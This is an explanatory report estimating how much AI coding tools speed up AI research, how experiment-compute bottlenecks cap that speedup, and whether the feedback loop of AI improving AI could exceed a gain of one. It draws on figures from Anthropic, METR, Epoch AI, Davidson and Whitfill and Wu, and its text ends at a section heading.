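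Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines in total, they must write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Low-stakes code now takes up about a quarter of their coding time but accounts for about three-quarters of the lines. The value of all their code has risen 6.2-fold rather than eightfold, and their uplift is 2.5.

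Uplift falls to 2.3 if 90% of coding time before AI was low-stakes, and rises to 2.7 if 30% was. Kwa rejects shares outside this range because a share of 10% would require a 139-fold speedup on low-stakes code, and a share above 90% would leave too little time for the large experiments and careful review that frontier research involves.

### What could bring uplift below 2

If half of research time is spent on coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2 for a fourfold rise in code output. The true uplift is therefore below 2 if more than half of Anthropic's eightfold rise is illusory and AI does not help with other work. Kwa considers three ways this could happen.

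AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Kwa uses a central estimate of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in code output. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1, and the version with two kinds of code gives 1.8 to 2.1. Using 1.22 instead of 1.83, the simple formula gives 2.6, and using 2.57 it gives 1.8.

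Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models do not seem much wordier, so most of the later rise to 8 times should be real. Even if all of the first 2.5-fold increase came from wordiness, the remaining 3.2-fold increase would imply an uplift of 1.8. But code could also get wordier as output speeds up, because researchers who produce code that fast may stop reading and trimming it.

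Researchers may also write code that works but barely matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Some code is useful to the company but isn't research, so it doesn't necessarily bring the next model closer. For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years.

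If people choose their tasks sensibly, such code has a minimum value. Someone who spends an hour on a side project with a 25-fold speedup could have spent that hour writing important code by hand. The side project must therefore be worth at least 1/25 as much as important code that would take equally long to write by hand. The model already includes diminishing returns to extra code, so it needs a further discount only if researchers write more of this code than it predicts.

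The third possibility is that researchers do not divide their time sensibly. Coding with agents can be fun, but the model counts every hour spent on it as evidence that the code is valuable. Suppose researchers have gone from spending half of their time on coding to three-quarters, purely because they enjoy it. Code output is still eight times the old level, but they do only half as much of everything else, so uplift is √(8 × 0.5) = 2. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI improves.

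Kwa also considers whether average code output per contributor rose because occasional contributors dropped out of Anthropic's count, which includes anyone who wrote merged code in the previous twelve months. He thinks this unlikely, and new contributors from sales or other departments would pull the average down. The count also includes people outside research, so if product teams account for most of the growth, research has sped up less than the average suggests.

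### Objections and outside evidence

Kwa published his note with a comment from Nate Rush on a draft. Rush agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, for which the formula gives an uplift of 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa does about which people the average covers.

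Kwa replies that uplift could be below 2 only if one or more of his caveats had a very large effect. This seems too strong, because the effects multiply. His own correction for wordiness brings his estimate nearly down to 2, and Rush gets 1.6 with two moderate corrections. Counting AI's help with other work would raise these estimates, but a 1.3-fold speedup there would raise Rush's only to about 1.8.

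Redwood Research had made a similar argument in October 2025. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI lets people generate a lot of code of very little value with little effort. A reader objected that developers are still responsible for what they commit, so for the argument to hold, the quality of committed code must have fallen a long way.

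Later data from Anthropic suggest that code written by agents is similar in quality to code written by hand. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted AI agents. According to a summary on PyTorchKR, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters went on to add much more code. The summary also reports that colleagues deleted or reverted agent-written and hand-written code at similar rates when the same person had committed both to the same directory in the same month.

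These comparisons are limited because engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have started just when they had a lot of code to write. Low deletion rates are also weak evidence that code is concise or useful, since an unneeded tool can work correctly and stay in the codebase for years.

Data from other companies allow a rough check on the step from code to output. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30%. Firms completed slightly more software tasks, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks did not get noticeably larger either. If half of working time goes to coding, Kwa's formula would predict a 14% rise in output.

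The prediction is slightly too high, and a slightly smaller share of coding time would bring it within the limit. But the formula looks more like an upper estimate than a central one. Chen and Stratton attribute the shortfall to code review, which took longer and sent back more changes for revision. Anthropic also found that human review has become a bottleneck. Its eightfold figure counts only merged code, so changes still waiting for review do not inflate it. However, hurried reviewers may let weaker code through.

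A better measure of output would be based on what code does rather than its length. Epoch AI tried this on the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by asking three frontier models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each merged change. By their estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' active days produced work that would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours. This method should remove much of the effect of verbose code, but it still counts a needless feature at the full time it would have taken to build.

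### What the quarterly figures imply

Growth in code output between quarters gives a rough estimate of marginal uplift, the quantity that matters for the loop gain. Output rose 3.2-fold between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If researchers spend half their time coding, uplift rose from 1.6 to 2.8 over that period, a factor of about 1.8.

If AI code was 1.83 times as wordy in both quarters, the correction for wordiness cancels out, so this ratio avoids one of the main problems with the estimate of total uplift. The choice of σ matters more than it did for that estimate, however, because the cancellation near an output of e² does not occur at 2.5. The ratio is 1.6 at σ = 0.5 and 2.0 at σ = 2.

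As in METR's survey, some of the rise probably came from practice and wider use rather than from better models. Because research also needs compute, the overall pace of progress would have risen by less than researcher uplift did.

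## How experiment compute limits faster researchers

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because researchers have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips. Suppose a team has enough chips for ten experiments a week and needs the whole week to design and code them. If an AI assistant halves the time this takes, the team could prepare twenty experiments a week, but it can still run only ten. The spare time still helps, because the team can pick the best ten of twenty ideas to test.

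The research speedup is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the overall pace of AI progress. The gap between this speedup and researcher uplift affects the transmission factor m, because better models add less to research effort if a shortage of chips limits the researchers.

### What AI companies spend on experiments

AI companies use most of their R&D compute for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went into the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% paid for trial runs, basic research, synthetic training data and models that were never released.

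Both figures are rough. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs, and for GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days.

Two smaller Chinese companies disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

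| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends largely on its Hailuo video models, one of which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training compute. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

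Later figures for the largest companies don't separate experiments from final runs. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's R&D compute spending at $4.1 billion and reports a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Experiments now also compete for chips with coding agents, and the value of the coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month.

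All these figures measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments' share of computation is smaller than their share of spending.

To know whether compute for experiments is a bottleneck, we need to know how easily researchers can replace it. A large compute budget doesn't show this. A company might spend heavily on chips because it has no substitute for them, or because they are a cheap alternative to hiring.

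### From researcher uplift to research speedup

Kwa converts one into the other with a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

The exponents are elasticities that add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of progress. If compute stays the same, the second factor is 1. An uplift of 2.83, Kwa's simplest estimate from Anthropic's code output, then gives a speedup of 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77. To double the pace, uplift would have to reach 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. Kwa thinks that would require AI to automate more than 90% of coding.

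The rule helps reconcile two statements from Anthropic. Its researchers reported a fourfold increase in their output in March 2026, but in April the company said that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. An uplift of 4 would give a speedup of 2.1, which contradicts the April statement, while an uplift of 2.83 is consistent with it. So if Greenblatt's exponents are right and Anthropic judged its own pace correctly, the researchers overestimated their uplift.

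More compute also speeds up progress, and tripling it multiplies the pace by about 1.6. In Kwa's example, a company gets eight times the compute over two years while uplift reaches 3.5. Its pace rises about fivefold, with a factor of 2.5 from the added compute and 2 from faster researchers.

The exponents are judgement calls, and the estimated speedup is sensitive to them. If researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing models, the spending-share method gives labour an exponent of 0.33 instead of 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 would then give a speedup of only 1.4, and doubling the pace would require an eightfold uplift.

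A rule of this form sets no upper limit on the pace of progress, whatever its exponents. Each 1% of extra uplift adds 0.55% to the pace, whether uplift is 2 or 2 million, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast on the same chips. The rule may be a fair approximation for small changes in uplift, but it is hard to believe for very large ones.

### Where the ceiling comes from

Economists allow for a limit with the constant-elasticity production function, the same kind of function that Kwa uses to combine code with other work:

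pace of progress = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour and K is experiment compute, both relative to their present levels, and α is the weight on labour. The substitution parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0 the function has the same form as Greenblatt's rule. If ρ is negative, labour and compute are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress.

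To find the ceiling, keep K at 1 and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, which leaves

maximum pace = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, the pace of research can rise to at most 0.5^(−5) = 32 times its present level. At ρ = −1 the limit is 0.5^(−1) = 2, so an unlimited number of perfect researchers would only double the pace.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
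|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses ceilings like these to state the bottleneck objection before arguing against it. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which caps the speedup at between about 2 and 100 times. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, so if AI research resembled manufacturing, it could never go more than about six times as fast on today's chips.

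Current data can hardly tell these cases apart. With equal weights, an uplift of 2.83 gives a speedup of 1.7 at ρ = 0, 1.6 at ρ = −0.2 and 1.5 at ρ = −1. No existing measurement of the pace of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish a speedup of 1.5 from one of 1.7.

The loop gain falls long before research effort nears its ceiling, because the gain depends on how much the next 1% of labour adds to research effort. At ρ = −0.2, that increase shrinks from 0.5% at the start to 0.39% with ten times the labour and 0.2% with a thousand times. Forethought's median values hold it at 0.5% and give a loop gain of 1.2 after full automation. If research effort in that model followed the function with ρ = −0.2 instead, the gain would drop below one once AI labour had grown 5.4-fold. Research effort would by then be little more than double its starting level, although its ceiling is 32 times that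 level.

That calculation assumes the company can never run more experiments than it does at the start, which Davidson disputes. Some models go further and leave labour out. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute and the current level of algorithms, so faster researchers make no difference and slower growth in compute means slower growth in capability. It is also common to leave out experiment compute instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does this, so a shortage of chips could push m below the limits it derives.

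### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

The first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution for AI research came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know above all whether σ is above or below one. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then in their model:

- With σ below one, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and the loop can sustain an acceleration only if ideas get easier to find.
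- With σ equal to one, the gain is λ/β times the weight on labour.
- With σ above one, labour can take over from compute, and the gain approaches λ/β, the full returns to research effort.

Their method relies on relative prices. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers. If the two are easy to substitute, companies should buy much more than ten times as much compute per researcher. If both are essential, companies should buy less than ten times as much, because extra chips are of little use without people to plan the experiments. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the relationship is

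ln(compute per researcher) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook and the price of compute from chip rental rates. DeepMind's accounts and OpenAI's early ones gave them reliable wage data, but for other years and companies they estimated wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, which is the ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

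Two versions of the model were fitted. In the first, a chip-hour is as useful for research in 2024 as in 2014. In the second, research progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, which is proportional to research compute divided by training compute. In this version, if the largest training run grows tenfold, a company needs ten times as much research compute to learn as much as before.

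The two versions give opposite answers (standard errors in brackets):

| Data used | σ if raw compute matters | σ if near-frontier experiments matter |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted price of compute | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

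In the first version, researchers can easily stand in for compute. In the second, σ is indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the minus signs are presumably noise or a sign that something is wrong with the data or the model.)

The answers differ because the two versions imply opposite price trends. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on them, which is what one would expect if chips can replace people. But the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. If companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments that were getting more expensive, they probably couldn't replace them with people.

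The standard errors understate the uncertainty. Whitfill and Wu also report larger ones from a simulation, 0.66 and 0.42 for the main estimates. With these larger errors, the 95% interval for the first version is still entirely above one, and the interval for the second reaches only about 0.7. The choice of version therefore matters more than the noise within either.

Neither version is easy to trust. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. The missing data affects the second version more. Because research compute is always a third of training compute in their dataset, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and they warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Assuming this fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation,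 which helps explain why the second version fits the data so closely (R² = 0.98).

The last row of the table treats better algorithms as a further fall in the price of compute, since they let the same chips run more experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one and 2.58 is above it. A value of 0.89 would cap progress at roughly 300 times the present pace, with equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

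### Do useful experiments have to grow with the models?

The two versions differ on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If a new method works equally well at every scale, a company can test it with little compute and then apply it to its largest model, but small tests will miss methods that help only in large runs. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found partly support the view that small tests are not enough. But their experiments were small, so small experiments can reveal such a trend if researchers look for it.

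Davidson argues that the number of experiments matters more than the amount of compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability and twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. Then m is 1, the gain equals r, and there is no ceiling.

This reply fails if experiments have to stay near the frontier. Better algorithms make both a company's experiments and its largest training run more powerful, so an experiment that uses 1% of the compute of the largest run still uses 1%. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithmic progress cancels out of the ratio for this reason. A company could avoid this by holding its best model at a fixed capability and training it with less and less compute. It could then run more near-frontier experiments, but it would give up smarter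 AI researchers.

Davidson's second argument against the frontier version draws on the past decade, when training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

A commenter on his post replies that this may not hold for individual companies. A company can spend half its compute on 500 experiments, each using 0.1% of the total, whether its total budget is $1 million or $100 million. Davidson believes companies increased their largest runs faster than their overall compute, but he isn't confident. OpenAI's figures for 2024 suggest that it could still afford such experiments. The $4.5 billion it spent outside final runs would have paid for about 900 experiments, each costing 1% as much as all that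 year's final runs together.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt objects that the simple production function can't explain the past. He estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that buying more chips was pointless, yet companies kept buying them. One reply is that chips also became far cheaper, so companies would have bought more of them per researcher unless compute and labour were perfect complements. Davidson nevertheless accepts the objection and takes it as further evidence that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version. He thinks it has less force against the frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments per company has changed by far less than eight orders of magnitude.

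Greenblatt argues against that version with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose employees think ten times as slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company would surely make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. If so, a company whose employees think ten times as fast and are all as good as OpenAI's best should progress about ten times faster, because it would be a strange coincidence if extra ability stopped mattering at exactly the level of today's researchers.

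Davidson thinks this is probably the strongest argument against the frontier version, though not a decisive one. A defender could say that the slow company has more chips than it can use, so labour is its bottleneck. Real AI companies are not in that position, because their researchers keep asking for more compute. They also pay very high salaries for the best researchers, which suggests that more labour and more compute would both still help. This evidence is about today's balance between the two, and doesn't show what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold.

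### Choosing better experiments

When chips are scarce, a researcher can still help by choosing more informative experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if compute is fully used and an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human, the company should run no copies of it, because each of its experiments would displace one that was at least as good. This is too strict, since AI researchers can also write code, spot bugs and stop failing runs early. But the kind of uplift still matters, because AI that writes code faster lengthens the queue for chips, while AI with better judgement helps researchers learn more from each experiment. Anthropic's finding that Claude is much weaker at choosing goals than at carrying out experiments suggests that today's uplift comes mostly from faster coding.

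Economists' estimates of ρ describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become smarter or think faster. Davidson expects later AI systems to provide more of these gains in intelligence and speed. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median answer was six times. That gain would reach the ceiling of about six implied by the manufacturing estimate without any superhuman ability. However, these are only eight people's guesses, and they may overrate the importance of talent in their own field.

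He also doubts that a ratio estimated when labour and capital varied by a factor of about two can predict the effect of a millionfold increase. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise to use whatever is plentiful. A factory with twice the workers and the same machines is crowded at first, but its managers eventually find a better layout. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also focus on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better software around existing models.

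Reorganisation does little to help when experiments have to run one after another. Davidson grants that this constraint will slow research to some extent and that Greenblatt's historical argument doesn't address it.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, so compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it after a few orders of magnitude of progress. The early effect is larger than this suggests, since a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up progress 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only 10-fold if ρ is −0.2. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better algorithms alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

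## Multiplying the parts into one estimate

The loop gain is the product of three factors: the returns to research effort, the response of effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had usable estimates for the first and third, but almost no evidence on how much a more capable AI raises research effort. They therefore calculated how large that effect would have to be for progress to accelerate, and compared the result with reported uplift. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

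### The 15% threshold

The calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so the returns to research effort are ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.
2. Capability rises by about 6.5 index points each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). Doubling efficiency is therefore worth 4.5 points, and a tenfold gain is worth 15.
3. The loop gain reaches one when 1 × 6.5 × x = 1, where x is the proportional increase in research effort per index point. This gives x = 1 / 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15%.

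Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the threshold with two versions of Claude. By their figures, Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the threshold if the newer model had made the company's research 15% more productive. But Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, and in its September data the gap is 1.8 points. With that gap, Opus 4.8 would have needed to raise productivity by about 30%.

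The figure of 6.5 is the slope of a line fitted to models' index scores against the logarithm of their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute does, because either doubles effective compute. They consider this figure the best measured of the factors.

The assumption fails if new algorithms help mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms raise capability only until efficiency catches up with training compute. With compute fixed, the response would eventually drop from 6.5 to zero and the loop would stop. They also give a reason to doubt this outcome. Companies may have invented algorithms for large runs because their runs kept growing, and with a fixed stock of chips, companies might look for algorithms that suit smaller runs.

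The index's rate of growth also provides a check on the slope. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, a slope of 6.5 implies a rise of about 17 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. Either compute has grown more slowly than usual, or the slope is closer to 5.4.

### What a fourfold uplift implies

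For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Spread evenly over those points, a fourfold increase is

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 and by returns of 1 gives a loop gain of 0.56. To reach a gain of one over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research effort by e^(16 × 0.154), which is almost 12.

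Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures how much AI helps people, and people are only one input to research. Both problems make 0.56 too high.

The gain also depends on which models are compared. Anthropic's staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview is about as capable as Claude Fable 5, the gap is 21 points rather than 16, and the gain falls to 0.44. But METR's first trial put uplift in early 2025 at 0.84, and starting from that instead of 1 raises the gain to 0.63.

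### Changing one input at a time

Other published estimates can go into the same formula, including estimates of labour's share of research, for which Kwa uses an exponent of 0.55. Redwood Research quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times the one it observes, or roughly 40. That implies a much smaller exponent of 0.19. Redwood Research is very sceptical of this estimate and guesses that an uplift of about 5 would be enough, which implies an exponent of 0.43.

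Some estimates of uplift itself are also lower. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cites a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that AI had multiplied research labour by 1.7.

Cunningham and colleagues did not publish the gains in this table. They are new arithmetic with their formula, and each row changes only what it names:

| Changed input | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5 times a year | 0.21 |
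| Efficiency grows 6 times a year | 0.92 |
| Efficiency grows 10 times a year | 1.18 |
| Research effort doubles each year | 0.89 |
| Research effort quadruples each year | 0.45 |
| Capability response of 5.4 points | 0.47 |
| Uplift of 2.83 | 0.42 |
| Uplift of 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Uplift of 4, with a labour exponent of 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Uplift of 4, with a labour exponent of 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Uplift of 2.83, with a labour exponent of 0.55 | 0.23 |

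Defensible inputs give gains both below and above one. Varying only the growth rate of efficiency moves the gain from 0.21 to 1.18, because faster growth implies higher returns to research effort. At tenfold growth, the gain reaches one if each index point adds about 7% to research effort, and a reported figure of 9% exceeds that. At sixfold growth, the required increase is just over 9%, slightly more than the reported figure.

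The only row with a gain above one combines the highest rate of efficiency growth with the staff's own estimate of their uplift. With an uplift of 2.83 and a labour exponent of 0.55, tenfold growth gives a gain of 0.49.

That row also fits badly with the index. At 6.5 points per factor of e, a tenfold efficiency gain adds 15 points a year before counting any growth in training compute, but the best score has risen by only 14. Efficiency growth times the capability response is simply the number of index points that algorithms add each year, so the formula reduces to

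G = (points per year from algorithms × effort per point) / growth rate of effort

If algorithms supplied all 14 points, a fourfold uplift would give a gain of 1.10. If they supplied half, it would give 0.55.

The two growth rates also come from different periods, since the tripling of research effort is from the years before coding agents and the tenfold rate of efficiency growth dates from February 2026. If AI quadrupled research effort in the 15 months between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, it tripled effort each year on top of the growth in staff and chips. Total effort then grew ninefold a year, so tenfold efficiency growth implies returns of about 1 and a gain of 0.59. This adjustment probably overcorrects, because efficiency takes time to respond to extra effort.

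### The value of the latest index points

The 9% is an average over 16 points, but the loop depends on how much the next point adds. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold increase, each recent point would be worth 17% and the gain would now be 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues expect a pattern like this, noting that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The index is consistent with such a pattern, since Epoch AI warns that other quantities need not rise in proportion to the score.

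The best evidence on recent models is a pilot trial, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave every participant eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. The two models are 7.5 index points apart, so each point corresponds to a speedup of about 8%.

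Anthropic's code output and METR's survey of technical workers allow similar calculations. These gains are also new arithmetic, with returns of 1 and a capability response of 6.5:

| Evidence | Increase in uplift | Index points | Effect per point | Loop gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot trial, Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 | 1.8 times | 7.5 | 8% | 0.51 |
| Code output, late 2025 to mid-2026 | 1.8 times | 7.8 | 7% | 0.49 |
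| Survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | 1.5 times | 14 | 3% | 0.20 |

The trial avoids the selection problems of earlier ones, but it covers only one task, which suits AI well. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, and anyone can verify the result of this task by timing a script. Much of research is harder to check, so 1.8 is probably too high for a researcher's whole job.

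The index scores also have error. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 could be from about 4 to 11 points. With the same speedup, the gain would then be between 0.34 and 0.98, not counting any error in the speedup itself.

The figure from code output assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that Anthropic's staff moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8. The staff had access to unreleased models, so the true capability gap between their old and new models is uncertain. If they moved from Opus 4.5 to something as capable as Fable 5, the gap was 12.5 points and the gain was 0.30.

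Code output is weak evidence that the effect per point may be growing. The same method gives a gain of 0.36 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 and 0.49 afterwards, but changing the assumed models could erase this modest rise. The survey is evidence against growth, since respondents expected a smaller proportional increase over the following year than over the year before.

With returns of 1, all three estimates are below one. Tenfold efficiency growth would raise the trial and code estimates to 1.07 and 1.02, but a labour exponent of 0.55 would then bring both below 0.6. The estimates therefore still depend on the other inputs, even with recent data on uplift.

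### Estimating the missing factor from spending

Cunningham and colleagues propose another way to find the response of research effort to capability, which needs no trial or survey. It treats a better AI as equivalent to more copies of the old one. If C is capability and K is the compute that runs AI researchers, the effective amount of AI labour is

C^γ × K

where γ measures the value of capability relative to quantity. A 1% increase in capability is worth γ% more AI researchers. If a company divides its budget well, 1% more AI researchers raises research effort by S_K%, where S_K is the share of research spending that goes on running them. The missing factor is therefore γ × S_K.

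They put γ at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, so one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying γ by 6.5 gives about one to two doublings of the number of AI researchers for each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. Forethought uses two, based on different evidence. With returns of 1, the loop gain lies between S_K and twice S_K, so a company that spent 10% of its research budget on AI labour would have a gain of 0.1 to 0.2.

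The formula also gives the share of spending at which the gain would reach one:

| Yearly growth of efficiency | Share needed if γ is 0.3 | Share needed if γ is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 51% | Over 100% |
| 6 times | 31% | 63% |
| 10 times | 24% | 49% |

Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share. Even if coding inference had reached 20% of OpenAI's research compute by July 2026, and compute made up two-thirds of research spending, AI labour would account for only 13% of the budget. With returns of 1, the gain would be between 0.13 and 0.26.

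This method is hard to reconcile with the fourfold uplift. For each index point to add 9% to research effort, AI labour would have to take up 29% to 58% of research spending, and Cunningham and colleagues think its share is still low compared with staff and experiments. The staff may have overestimated their uplift, but a low share could also understate what AI is worth. OpenAI increased its use of agents 100-fold in six months, so it was probably using too few of them at the start. While a company uses too few agents, an extra dollar spent on them buys more research than a dollar spent elsewhere.

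The range for γ is also weak. It draws on a 2023 study of how far extra computing when a model is used can make up for less training, and it divides results from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

The calibration leaves out a second loop, in which better algorithms can make AI researchers cheaper to run. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the main one and could raise the total above the threshold even when the main loop alone is below it. They think the second loop is weak for now because spending more on agents soon stops helping. In a METR experiment, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500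 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run.

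## What a faster pace of progress says about the gain

Researchers can also work backwards from the pace of AI progress, without measuring each link of the loop. If AI speeds up research, capability scores should rise faster than they used to. This top-down method has three steps:

1. Plot capability against time and look for a date when the trend became steeper.
2. Estimate how much of the change came from other causes, such as faster growth in training compute, more hiring or a new training technique.
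3. Attribute the rest to AI.

The method doesn't depend on what researchers believe about their own productivity, or on how much of their time they used to spend coding. But its last step has the same weakness as measures of algorithmic progress, because the effect of any cause that researchers overlook is counted as AI's contribution. The result is also a research speedup, and converting it to the loop gain requires further assumptions.

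### METR's assessment of Anthropic

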